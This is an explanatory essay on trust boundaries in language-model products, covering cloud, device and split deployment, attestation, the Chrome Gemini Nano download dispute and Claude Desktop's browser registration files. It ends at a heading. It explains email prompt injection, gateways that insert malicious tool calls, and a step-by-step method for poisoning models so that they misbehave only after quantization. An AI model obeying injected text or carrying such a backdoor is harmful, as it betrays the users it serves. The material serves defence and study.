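# Trust boundaries between cloud services, edge devices and users in platforms built on language models

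## Trust boundaries, and where a language model can run

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. Chatbots, writing aids and software agents that book travel or edit files run on such models. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. For several years most people could use a capable model only over the internet, on its provider's servers. Many models now also run on edge devices, computers near the user and outside the provider's data centre, such as a phone, a laptop, a home hub or an office server. Some products split the work between device and cloud. Where the model runs affects who can read a person's messages, who can copy the weights and who can act in that person's name.

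Security engineers analyse such systems by looking for trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass between parties or components that do not deserve the same degree of trust. For example, the delivery address form on a shop's website is at a trust boundary, so the shop's software has to check what a stranger types there before it reaches the shop's records.

To trust a component, in the sense used here, is to be open to harm if it fails. A tenant trusts everyone who holds a key to the flat, including a former tenant who never returned one. Designers usually try to need less of this kind of trust. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document on how one computer can check another. Trust is a choice about another system, and trustworthiness is a quality of that system that may or may not justify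 the choice. The trusted computing base of a security promise is everything that must work correctly for the promise to hold.

Many parties have some access to, or influence over, a system built on a language model. The user supplies the prompts and personal data. The device maker builds the chips and controls the signing keys that identify them as genuine. The operating system controls which apps can open the mailbox or the microphone, and can itself read nearly everything that any app can. The app developer writes the standing instructions that accompany the user's words and chooses where to send the combined text. The model publisher trains the weights and may want to keep them secret from the people who run them. The cloud operator controls the servers. Outsiders can also write text that the model reads. With email, this includes anyone who has the user's address.

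*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 security studies of cloud models, adds intermediaries, the resellers and gateways that carry traffic between an app and a model. The review also points out that each branch of research tends to assume a different attacker. Work on encrypted computation assumes a provider that snoops on users, work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, and work on model theft treats the provider as the victim, but a real product faces all of these threats at once.

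### Memory, and the four arrangements

A user who cares about privacy might prefer that everything stay on the phone. Memory is the main obstacle, and the arithmetic is short. A mid-sized model has 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each,

8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 billion bytes = 16 GB.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits into less memory. The same model takes 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering for Large Language Models*, credit these two formats with bringing large models to consumer graphics cards and even phones.

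The model also needs working memory, because while it processes text it keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read so far. A model with 32 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes a number, needs about 131,000 bytes per token, so 8,000 tokens of unread mail would take another gigabyte. A phone with 8 GB of memory has to hold all this alongside the operating system and the open apps. Much larger models don't fit even when compressed, since 400 billion weights at 4 bits still need 200 GB. The phone therefore has to run a smaller model, or some of the work has to be done elsewhere. That leaves four possible arrangements.

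The oldest arrangement puts everything in the cloud. The device sends and receives text, and the model's weights never leave the provider's servers. This suits the provider, but the customer has to hand over every word and rely on the provider's assurance about which model produced the answer. Such assurances have a mixed record. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies serving Meta's openly published Llama models, in which 11 of 31 services gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the original weights.

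When the whole model runs on the device, the user's prompts can stay there, but the publisher's weights are exposed because they sit on hardware that somebody else owns. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), which Google commissioned from the security consultancy NCC Group, was an early survey of the risks. It names three things to protect: the publisher's model, the user's data, and the separation between several people's accounts on one machine. It lists malware and spyware developers as attackers, along with "general users", who might tamper with a model to switch off its filters, so the phone's owner is both someone to protect and a potential attacker.

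NCC Group focused mostly on the graphics chips (GPUs) that do the arithmetic for a local model. A GPU shares memory with the rest of the machine through driver software that runs with high privileges. Of seven previously unknown Android flaws that researchers caught attackers using in 2021, five were in GPU drivers. Another flaw, LeftoverLocals, let one program on a device read what another had left in the GPU's memory, including the text of prompts to a language model. Local processing therefore keeps a prompt from the cloud operator, but not necessarily from everything else on the phone. The 2024 list is dated in one respect, because its attackers all need code on the device or physical access to it, and it leaves out those who only send an email.

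The third option is split inference, in which the device runs the first part of a model and a server runs the rest. Instead of text, the server receives activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Activations look like noise to a person, but they can leak the text that produced them.

In the fourth arrangement, a small model on the device answers what it can and passes hard requests to a larger model in the cloud, as Apple's devices do with Private Cloud Compute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, give an example from online shopping, where a light model handles product searches and order tracking locally and a cloud model handles product comparisons. They cite Amazon for savings of up to 50% in response time and 30% in cost. The drawback is that the trust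 boundary can move from one request to the next, and users cannot tell where each request went unless the app shows them.

### One request, followed through every crossing

Suppose a phone pairs a small local model with a larger cloud model, and its owner says, "Summarize my unread mail and turn the heating down." The local model works out what the request involves. The mail is long, so the phone sends it to the cloud model to summarize. The heating company's own online service controls the heating.

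| Crossing | What passes | Who could read it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to assistant app | The spoken request | Operating system; any app with access to the microphone | Operating system; assistant app |
| Mailbox to the model's input | The unread messages | Mail provider; mail app; operating system | Every sender, who chooses the words; mail provider |
| App to local model | Instructions, request and mail as one text | Operating system; malware that gets past the GPU's memory protection | App developer; anyone able to replace the weights |
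| Phone to cloud, across the network | The same text, encrypted | Nobody on the way, though an onlooker sees its size, timing and source | Nobody undetected, though an onlooker with control of the line can block it |
| Gateway to cloud model | The text, often decrypted at the gateway | Gateway operator; cloud operator | Both, and either can substitute another model |
| Cloud back to phone | The summary and any proposed action | Gateway operator; cloud operator; partly, an onlooker who measures packet sizes | Gateway operator; cloud operator |
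| Assistant to heating service | A temperature setting and an access credential | Operating system; heating company | Assistant app; indirectly, whoever influenced the model's output |
| Heating service to thermostat | The setting | Heating company | Heating company; anyone who has taken over the account |

The mailbox row is unusual because encryption and passwords do nothing against an email's sender, who is entitled to send it. The danger is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outside source, such as an email, as if it were an instruction from its user. One of the unread messages might contain an instruction to forward the latest bank statement. Zhou and colleagues draw a trust boundary inside the model's input, between the developer's instructions, the user's request and third-party content, but observe that nothing in current models enforces it. All three kinds of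 text reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. An operating system can stop one app from reading another's files because the hardware marks which memory belongs to which app, but nothing comparable marks the words of an email as third-party content.

Network encryption is stronger, but it still leaks some information. Many cloud services send an answer one token at a time, each in its own encrypted packet, so the length of the packet reveals the length of the token. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on these lengths, reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses, and inferred the topic of 55%. Other customers of the same service can sometimes learn about a user's prompts too. To save work, servers store the processed beginnings of recent prompts, so a request that starts the same way gets a faster reply. An attacker can time the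 replies to confirm guesses about someone else's prompt. An audit of 17 providers in late 2024 detected such stores at eight, seven of which shared them across users.

An app developer who wants to use several providers' models often sends every request through a gateway, a service that picks the provider and counts the usage. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), the app's encryption usually ends at the gateway, so its operator can read prompts, responses and credentials. The paper also cites a study of 428 gateways in which researchers found malicious code inserted into tool calls, the structured commands by which a model requests an action. The researchers also recorded one transfer out of a cryptocurrency wallet they had set up as bait. In the heating example, a dishonest gateway could return a good summary along with a command nobody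 requested.

The last chance to catch trouble is therefore when the model's output passes to the heating service. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output other software must validate before anything executes it. A few lines of ordinary code could accept temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees and reject everything else, regardless of what an email contained. The survey puts the programs that run and confine tools inside the trusted computing base, together with the weights, the developer's instructions and the password store. User input, outside content and tool results stay outside it. The mail summary is harder to protect with such a check, since no simple rule separates a fair summary from a slanted one.

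### How a device can check a server before it sends anything

The cloud operator appears in two rows of the table, and a privacy policy alone does not stop it from reading the mail. Some services try to prevent this with hardware. On an ordinary cloud machine, the hypervisor, which runs and separates the virtual machines on one physical computer, can read every customer's memory. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. On many cloud servers, the hardware also isolates the enclave from the hypervisor, so the operator's staff can start and stop the enclave but cannot see what it computes.

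A user far away cannot inspect the chip, so the device needs evidence. The basic piece is the measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded into an enclave; changing one character of the software gives a different fingerprint. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware that tells a distant party which software, by its measurement, is running there. Products differ in the details, but the check goes roughly like this:

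1. As the server starts, code fixed in its hardware measures the next program before that program runs. Each program then measures its successor, up to the software that runs the model.
2. The user's device sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server's hardware signs a statement containing the measurements, that random number and a public encryption key. The matching private key exists only inside the enclave.
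4. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate. It also checks that its own random number came back, because an operator could otherwise replay an old statement from before somebody changed the software.
5. The device compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the device encrypts the prompt with the enclave's public key and sends it. If anything fails, it sends nothing.

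Birkholz and colleagues allow a separate service to do the checking for the device, which saves effort but adds another party that the user has to trust. They also describe the same procedure in reverse, where a phone must prove its condition to a manufacturer's server before it receives the key to an encrypted model.

The fifth step has a weak spot because whoever writes the list of approved software could add a spying version for one afternoon, or for one user. A transparency log is a public, append-only list of hashes (short fingerprints) of approved software, from which entries cannot be removed unnoticed. Google's *Binary Transparency* attributes this property to a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single top value depends on every entry. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with three records. To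 check that the second is present, a client hashes it and gets the hashes of the other two from the log. It combines its own hash with the first record's, combines the result with the third record's, and compares the outcome with the published top value. For a log of a million entries, the client needs only about 20 hashes from the log. The device can therefore require the server to run only software that outsiders have had a chance to see, but the log does not ensure that anyone looks.

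An oblivious relay is a third-party server that hides the user's network address from the service and cannot read the request. Thomson and Wood specify a common version in *RFC 9458*. The device encrypts its request for the service's gateway and sends it to the relay, which forwards it from its own address. The reply returns the same way. The relay receives the user's address but only the gateway can read the content, so the user depends on their operators not sharing this information with each other. Thomson and Wood caution that this removes only the links that the connection itself creates. A mailbox full of letters that begin with the owner's name still identifies the owner, so most of the protection for the request above has to come from the enclave.

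These checks still require trust in the chip maker, so they do not fully meet the rule "never trust, always verify" that Liu and colleagues argue for. Every check in the sequence depends on a key that the chip maker installed or certified, and the device cannot verify the factory. Anyone who extracts such a key can forge the statements. A correct measurement also proves only which software is running, and that software may have a bug that leaks the mail.

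Users also cannot force a cloud operator to lock itself out; the operator has to choose to do so. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers and app developers could deploy 20 of them on their own. None of those 20 relies on special hardware or cryptography.

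## Chrome's 4 GB model: software makers and the user's own machine

When a model runs on the user's own computer, the cloud operator no longer sees the text it handles, but the user still has to trust whoever put the model there. In the spring of 2026, many people learned that Google's Chrome browser had been downloading a small language model, Gemini Nano, onto their computers without asking, as a single weights file of about 4 GB.

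Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and lawyer, documented the download on 4 May 2026 in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. Windows users had complained about the file for over a year, and Hanff wanted a case that Google could not blame on an unusual configuration. He got one by accident from an automated privacy audit of 100 websites, for which he had created a fresh Chrome profile (the folder that holds one user's settings and data) on a Mac on 23 April. A script loaded each page, waited five minutes and moved on, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse in that profile. On 29 April, a routine check of disk space revealed 4 GB of model weights in the profile.

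macOS keeps its own log of the files that programs create, change and delete, and Chrome cannot edit that log. It gave Hanff the times for the afternoon of 24 April:

- At 16:38:54 Chrome created a folder for the model.
- At 16:47:22 it unpacked the weights in a temporary folder, along with a list of revoked security certificates and another routine update.
- At 16:53:22 it moved the weights to their final place, 14 minutes and 28 seconds after it had created the folder.

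Chrome's own records contain the same model version number and show that Chrome had checked the Mac's graphics memory. Hanff thinks this check was part of deciding whether the machine qualified.

No person asked for the file, but it is less clear what triggered the download. Hanff points to a feature flag, a switch that Google can turn on remotely, for downloading the model in the background. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, last updated in November 2026) describes another route. The download normally starts when a website first calls one of Chrome's AI functions. If scam detection is active, a website can sometimes also start it shortly after a new profile starts up, just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's script was visiting websites in a new profile, so one of them may have triggered the download. That would not help Google much, since a website's code cannot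 consent for the user.

 

Hanff relied on reports from Windows users that the file comes back after deletion and did not test this himself. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes a test in which the reporter found the file on a Mac, deleted its folder, and saw it return several minutes later. A second Mac and a colleague's laptop did not have the file. The complaint also predates Hanff. *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (Steiner, 2025) answers a user who had switched off every Gemini Nano setting, deleted the folder and seen the model return. According to Google's current documentation, Chrome waits for a website's call before it downloads a deleted model again. If so, the file's return within minutes is hard to explain unless an open page made the call.

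### What the local model handles

Gemini Nano powers scam detection, page summaries, suggestions for grouping tabs and a drafting aid called "Help me write". Websites can also use it through functions for tasks such as summarizing and proofreading. Chrome runs a short graphics test to pick a larger or smaller version, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion weights.

The most visible AI feature in Chrome 147 is the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, which sends every query to Google's servers rather than to the local model. Hanff argues that people who know about the 4 GB file will assume AI Mode runs on it. He has no survey to support this, but the label doesn't indicate that queries leave the machine. The two also have separate controls, so a user who wants neither must switch off AI Mode and remove the model separately. A user therefore can't tell from the presence of a local model where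 a given piece of text goes. The same is true on Apple devices, which use either a local model or Apple's Private Cloud Compute without telling the user which.

In Chrome 147, the description beside the on-device AI switch in the settings said that the models run "without sending your data to Google servers". Version 148 dropped those words, which heise online confirmed on one of its own Macs (*Chrome*). On That Privacy Guy, Hanff gives three possible explanations: the statement was never accurate, it was about to become inaccurate, or Google's lawyers did not want to defend it.

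heise online suggests that Google may have been preparing for the Prompt API, which lets websites send their own requests to the local model. If so, the change need not mean that Chrome itself had started to send anything. A website that asks the local model to summarize a user's text can read both the text and the summary, and can pass them to its own server. When the website belongs to Google, the old promise would be wrong even though the model never left the laptop. This is only a guess, but it does show a limit of local processing, which keeps text from the model's provider and not from the website that supplies the prompt.

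### Google's reply

Google told Engadget that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model allows scam detection without sending data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model when the device runs low on resources. In February 2026, Google had begun rolling out a setting that deletes the model and stops further downloads.

The setting did come before the complaint. ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* (2026) described it on 19 January, when it was in a test version of the browser. Engadget found it in the ordinary settings menu and noted that Hanff had missed it. He had written that users could keep the file away only by using hidden flags or company policy tools, or by uninstalling Chrome. But Android Authority reported in May that the setting was still not available to everyone.

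Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, publicly defended the downloads, and Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the setting had appeared on his machine only after the model did. His records, however, show that one rollout switched on both the background download and the settings entry, which suggests that they arrived together. The missing prompt matters more than the timing, because a person who has never heard of the model has no reason to look for a setting that turns it off.

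Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reported in August that Google, on its help page, now asks for about 20 GB of free disk space, although the model still takes up only about 4 GB.

### A connection into other companies' browsers

Google put its model in its own browser's folder. Two weeks before that report, Hanff had described an app that wrote into other companies' browsers. In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, he recounts finding a file from Anthropic among those of Brave, a browser he uses partly for its security. He had installed Anthropic's Claude Desktop app but never its browser extension.

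Browsers run extensions in a sandbox, which keeps them away from the rest of the computer. Native Messaging is the official way for an extension to have the browser start a program outside the sandbox, where it runs with all of the user's permissions. The browser starts the program only if it finds a registration file that names both the program and the extension. Claude Desktop had written a registration file naming its own helper program and three extensions.

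On a second Mac, Hanff found identical files for seven browsers, though only two of them, Chrome and Brave, were on the machine. The app's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation. Hanff concluded that Claude Desktop rewrites the files at every launch, so they return after being deleted by hand. According to Anthropic's documentation, the browser connection in Claude Code, a related product, did not yet support Brave or Arc, two of the seven browsers.

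The files do nothing until one of the three extensions starts the helper program. With an extension installed, Claude can open tabs, read pages and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. Users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn confirmed Hanff's findings, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026). Hanff calls the arrangement dormant spyware and argues that the files give attackers more to target.

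It is debatable how much risk the registration file adds. Hanff cites Anthropic's own tests of the extension, in which prompt injection succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. Those rates matter to people who have the extension, which Hanff did not. The risk to everyone else is narrower, because an attacker would have to take over one of the three extensions and get it into the browser before using the registration to get out of the sandbox. Malware that already runs outside the browser gains little, since it could write a registration file itself, as Claude Desktop did.

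This is a weak trust boundary between software makers. Brave's developers can harden their own browser, but neither they nor the user had any say here. The browser treats a registration file in the right folder as approved by the user, and another app running under the user's account can put one there.

Malwarebytes looked for a rebuttal from Anthropic on 22 April and found none. Hanff formally demanded that the company remove the files within 72 hours. He reported in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post* that it had not answered his earlier messages either.

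### Whether the law requires consent

Hanff makes the same legal argument against both companies. It rests on Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. As he sets it out, nobody may store information on a user's device, or read information already there, without the user's prior consent. There is an exemption for what is strictly necessary to provide a service that the user has explicitly requested. The argument has three steps:

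1. Model weights and registration files are both information stored on the user's device. It does not matter that they contain nothing about the user, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule covers any information, personal or not.
2. The user did not consent, because neither program asked. A switch that the user may find later is an opt-out, and the rule requires agreement beforehand.
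3. The exemption does not apply. Chrome can browse the web without Gemini Nano, and Claude Desktop does not need a connection to an extension that the user never installed.

The first two steps look sound. Google's best defence is against the third step. Its emphasis on scam detection suggests it might argue that people expect a browser to protect them, and that local detection needs a local model. This argument is fairly convincing for someone who has turned on Enhanced Protection, the Chrome security feature that uses these models, but much less so for a profile that no human had ever used. Chrome also deletes the model when the disk fills up and keeps working without it, so the model can hardly be strictly necessary for browsing.

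Hanff's argument also has a difficulty, because it seems to cover almost every software update. Chrome unpacked the list of revoked certificates at the same time as the model, also without asking. The list presumably falls under the exemption, since a browser that accepts revoked certificates is unsafe. The underlying disagreement is over whether Gemini Nano is part of the browser or a separate product. Hanff considers it separate because it has a different purpose. Google presents it as a component of Chrome, and that position will get stronger if more of the browser's functions come to depend on the model.

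Hanff also alleges breaches of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Those claims are harder to support for the download alone, because the GDPR covers only personal data and the model's weights contain nothing about the person who receives them. He argues that Chrome's check of the user's hardware amounts to profiling.

His proposed remedy would avoid much of the dispute. Chrome would show a prompt with the file's size, or would wait to download the model until the user first chose a feature that needs it. The user might then have to wait, perhaps for a quarter of an hour on a connection like Hanff's. Scam detection would still need a prompt, since it runs in the background and users don't click to start it.

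Hanff complained about Claude Desktop to Malta's data protection commissioner on 27 April 2026 and published the correspondence on That Privacy Guy. On 5 May the commissioner's office transferred the complaint to Ireland, where the Anthropic company responsible for European users' data is based, and said its own powers under the ePrivacy rules covered only companies established in Malta. The GDPR lets one country's regulator take the lead for the whole EU, but the ePrivacy Directive has no such system. The office acknowledged this on 8 May, when it advised Hanff to complain to the Irish regulator directly.

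Hanff expects little from that, because the Irish regulator told him years earlier, over a different complaint, that it would not investigate ePrivacy violations for people outside Ireland. If both regulators have described their powers correctly, a user in Malta has nobody to enforce Article 5(3) against a company based in Ireland. The Maltese office did not consider whether Claude Desktop's files were lawful.

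## Compressed models: what quantization and downloaded files change

Chrome's users get Gemini Nano directly from Google. People who run openly published models often depend on both the publisher that trained the weights and whoever compressed them to fit on a laptop. The compressed version may come from a volunteer who uploads it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Publishers usually test the original weights, so the trust boundary lies between those weights and the compressed file that the user's device loads. Compression can change the model's behaviour, either by accident or because an attacker planned it.

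### Rounding three weights by hand

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, give the standard formula:

q = clip(round(x / S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

Here x is the original weight and q is the number stored in the file. The scale S is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent. The zero point Z is the whole number that represents a weight of zero. Clipping replaces any result outside the permitted range with the nearest number in it. Four bits can store 16 different numbers, so q runs from 0 to 15. When the model runs, the software calculates an approximate weight as S × (q − Z).

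Take S = 0.1 and Z = 8, and call the three weights A, B and C:

- A is 0.23. Dividing by 0.1 gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, and adding 8 gives 10. The recovered weight is 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2.
- B is −0.47. Dividing gives −4.7, which rounds to −5, and adding 8 gives 3. The recovered weight is −0.5.
- C is 0.94. Dividing gives 9.4, which rounds to 9, and adding 8 gives 17. That is too large, so clipping reduces it to 15, and the recovered weight is 0.7.

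A and B are each off by 0.03, while C is off by 0.24. Real formats avoid most clipping by giving each small block of weights its own scale, often based on the largest weight in the block.

Any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 is stored as 10, so the original value can't be recovered from the stored number, and two different full-precision models can become the same compressed model.

### A model that misbehaves only after compression

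Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, turned this into an attack on language models, adapting earlier work on image classifiers. It has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, and checks that it still misbehaves after quantization.
2. For each weight, the attacker calculates the interval of values that round to the same stored number.
3. The attacker trains the model to behave well again. Whenever a training step pushes a weight out of its interval, the attacker moves it back inside.

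The attacker then publishes the full-precision model, which now passes safety tests. Anyone who quantizes it gets the misbehaving model from step 1.

Suppose a toy model has the three weights above and refuses a harmful request only when they add up to more than 0.6.

| | A | B | C | Sum | Response to a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1, full precision | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.94 | 0.58 | Complies |
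| After step 3, full precision | 0.23 | −0.47 | 0.94 | 0.70 | Refuses |
| Either version, quantized | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 | Complies |

Retraining raised A and B by 0.06 each, which restored the refusal at full precision. Both weights stayed inside their intervals, so the file still stores 10, 3 and 15. C did not change, and the real attack also keeps the largest weight in each block fixed, because that weight sets the scale for the others.

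Egashira and colleagues tried this on StarCoder 3B, a model that writes code. At full precision, 82.6% of the poisoned model's code was free of the vulnerabilities they tested for, compared with 70.5% of the original model's. At 8 bits, the poisoned model's figure fell to 2.8%. They also trained Gemma 2B to advertise McDonald's, which it mentioned in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in up to 74.7% after quantization. The StarCoder result is more worrying because the published version of the poisoned model scored better than the original, so a user who compared security scores would have picked it.

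These attacks needed formats simple enough for the attacker to calculate every interval exactly. Many people instead use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, which are programs for running models locally. Its popular "k-quant" methods search for the scale and offset that minimize the rounding error in each block. Every weight in a block affects the result, so the attacker cannot calculate the intervals exactly.

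Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that rough intervals were good enough. They let each weight move only between its original value and its recovered value, which for A would mean between 0.2 and 0.23. This doesn't guarantee the same stored number, but it works for most weights. On Llama 3.1 8B with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF type, quantization had these effects:

- Mentions of McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 86.9% of answers.
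- Secure code fell from 99.9% to 20.0%.
- Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 24.2%.

A single poisoned model could also target nine GGUF types at once. The attack carried over only partly to GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounding. After GPTQ compression, a poisoned Qwen model still wrote code that was much less secure, but it mentioned McDonald's in only 1.1% of answers.

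A quantized model can misbehave even if everyone who handled the file after its publisher was honest. K-quants take more computation than simpler methods, so one person often does the conversion and shares the result. That person can follow every instruction correctly and still distribute such a model.

Later attacks are harder to remove and more effective. The attack in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* persists even if the user later trains the model on other data. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the idea to agents, where the hidden behaviour is an action instead of a sentence. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) reproduced several attacks to test defences. One, from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), made Gemma 2 2B refuse every harmless test request in all three compressed formats, although the model refused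 almost none at full precision. In all of these experiments, the researchers did the poisoning themselves.

### Whether ordinary compression weakens refusals

Most compressed models have no attacker behind them. Huang and colleagues argue that compression makes them less safe anyway. They start from three hardware limits, which they call walls:

- The memory wall is the space needed for the weights and working memory.
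- The quadratic wall comes from attention, the step in which the model compares every token with every other. A text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.
- The compute wall is the arithmetic for each new token, roughly two operations per weight. An 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion operations per token.

A developer who runs into hardware limits may quantize the model, delete some of its weights, split it between machines or adapt it with a small add-on. Huang and colleagues argue that each of these opens a route for attackers. They say little about another option, choosing a smaller model. They argue that the rounding in quantization turns smooth decision boundaries into steps, so slightly altering a prompt can change the answer. They also expect rounding errors to build up from layer to layer and amplify an attacker's changes.

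Hardware faults are another concern, because an attacker can sometimes flip a bit in memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it. Weight A is stored as 10, or 1010 in binary. Flipping the leading bit gives 0010, or 2, which changes the recovered weight from 0.2 to −0.6. Most single-bit flips in a 32-bit weight change it far less, but a flip in the exponent can multiply it enormously.

To help developers choose a model, they propose a combined score:

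score = (accuracy × jailbreak resistance × privacy) / (energy × memory × latency)

The study tested six small models on a T4 graphics card, at full precision and at 4 bits. Accuracy is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Jailbreak resistance is the share of ten harmful prompts that the model refuses. Each cell below gives the full-precision result first, then the 4-bit one.

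| Model | Refused, of 10 | Accuracy (%) | Privacy (%) | Memory (GB) | Latency (ms per token) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 → 3 | 68.9 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 54.8 | 7.12 → 2.11 | 83.4 → 47.0 | 0.03 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 → 10 | 59.5 → 57.5 | 70.6 → 70.3 | 2.88 → 1.08 | 43.1 → 95.5 | 1.57 → 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 → 8 | 57.3 → 56.4 | 64.5 → 63.6 | 4.88 → 2.08 | 36.4 → 68.9 | 1.03 → 0.58 |
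| Gemma 4 E2B | 9 → 9 | 47.9 → 43.8 | 71.9 → 72.9 | 9.52 → 6.29 | 102.6 → 165.1 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 → 8 | 59.9 → 59.9 | 80.4 → 78.2 | 2.10 → 2.10 | 61.3 → 70.1 | 0.98 → 0.73 |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 9 → 10 | 65.9 → 63.9 | 65.2 → 69.3 | 6.35 → 2.00 | 57.0 → 84.6 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

The refusal results do not support the argument. The "full-precision" Llama was itself a 4-bit file, so it can't serve as an uncompressed baseline. The other five models refused 39 of 50 prompts at full precision and 40 of 50 at 4 bits. Phi-3.5-mini was already highly compliant before compression, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test bit flips, deleted weights or split models, so those parts of their argument rest on reasoning and earlier research.

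The Llama row also gives some idea of the noise in the measurements, because latency differs by 14% between two runs of what appears to be the same model. The memory savings are much too large to be noise, and so are most of the slowdowns, which the paper's text partly misreports as improvements. Quantization made only Phi-3.5-mini faster.

The combined score counts speed twice because Huang and colleagues estimated energy by multiplying latency by an assumed 50 watts instead of measuring it. A model that runs twice as fast therefore scores four times as high. At 4 bits, Phi-3.5-mini scores 14 times as high as Gemma 4 E2B, even though it refuses three out of ten harmful prompts and Gemma refuses nine. The privacy figure is also a doubtful measure of leaked training data. The test puts secret strings into the model's prompt and checks how easily the model predicts them, which may show only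 that the model can copy text from its prompt.

Ten prompts are too few to detect a moderate change in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on hundreds of prompts each. In one test, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit versions, which should behave almost identically to the originals. The changes went both ways and left the overall rate about the same. At 4 bits, 8% to 18% of verdicts changed. Many replies in that test were close to the line between refusing and complying, so the figures may be higher than in ordinary use. Still, no model in the table shows more than one changed answer in ten, which is about what chance would produce.

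Kaya did find two real shifts, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Quantized Qwen2.5-3B did worse than the original when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to an AI judge, and by 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The remaining model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

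One possible explanation is that refusals are fragile, so any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would shift them. Kaya tested this by taking the rounding error of every weight and making altered versions of those errors. For weights A, B and C, the errors are −0.03, −0.03 and −0.24. One version reverses their signs to give 0.03, 0.03 and 0.24, another shuffles the errors between weights, and a third replaces them with random noise of the same overall size. If the size of the disturbance were what mattered, all three versions should have pushed refusals the same way.

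The shuffled and random errors changed Llama's compliance by 1.1 points on average, compared with 10.3 points for the real rounding error. The mirrored error seemed to change compliance slightly in the opposite direction. Half of the real error produced roughly half the effect. The shift therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, and two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently.

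This would explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. In GGUF files at Q4_K_M or higher precision, the judged refusal rate never moved by more than 3 points. But in 7 of 11 files made with GPTQ or AWQ, another method that relies on sample text, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of answers held up. The largest drop was in a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose. Kaya likewise found no significant shift from Q4_K_M in the two models tested with it. Kaya also cites *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) among the studies that found little change at 4 bits or found some models refusing more.

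The same quantization method can also give different results. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 23 points, while Kaya's showed no significant change. They used different prompts and software, so it is hard to tell which mattered. Results for Qwen3-4B conflict too. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a 4-bit version complied with 44% of harmful requests and the original with 36%. A test with ten prompts would probably have missed this moderate loss of safety.

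### Checking or repairing a downloaded file

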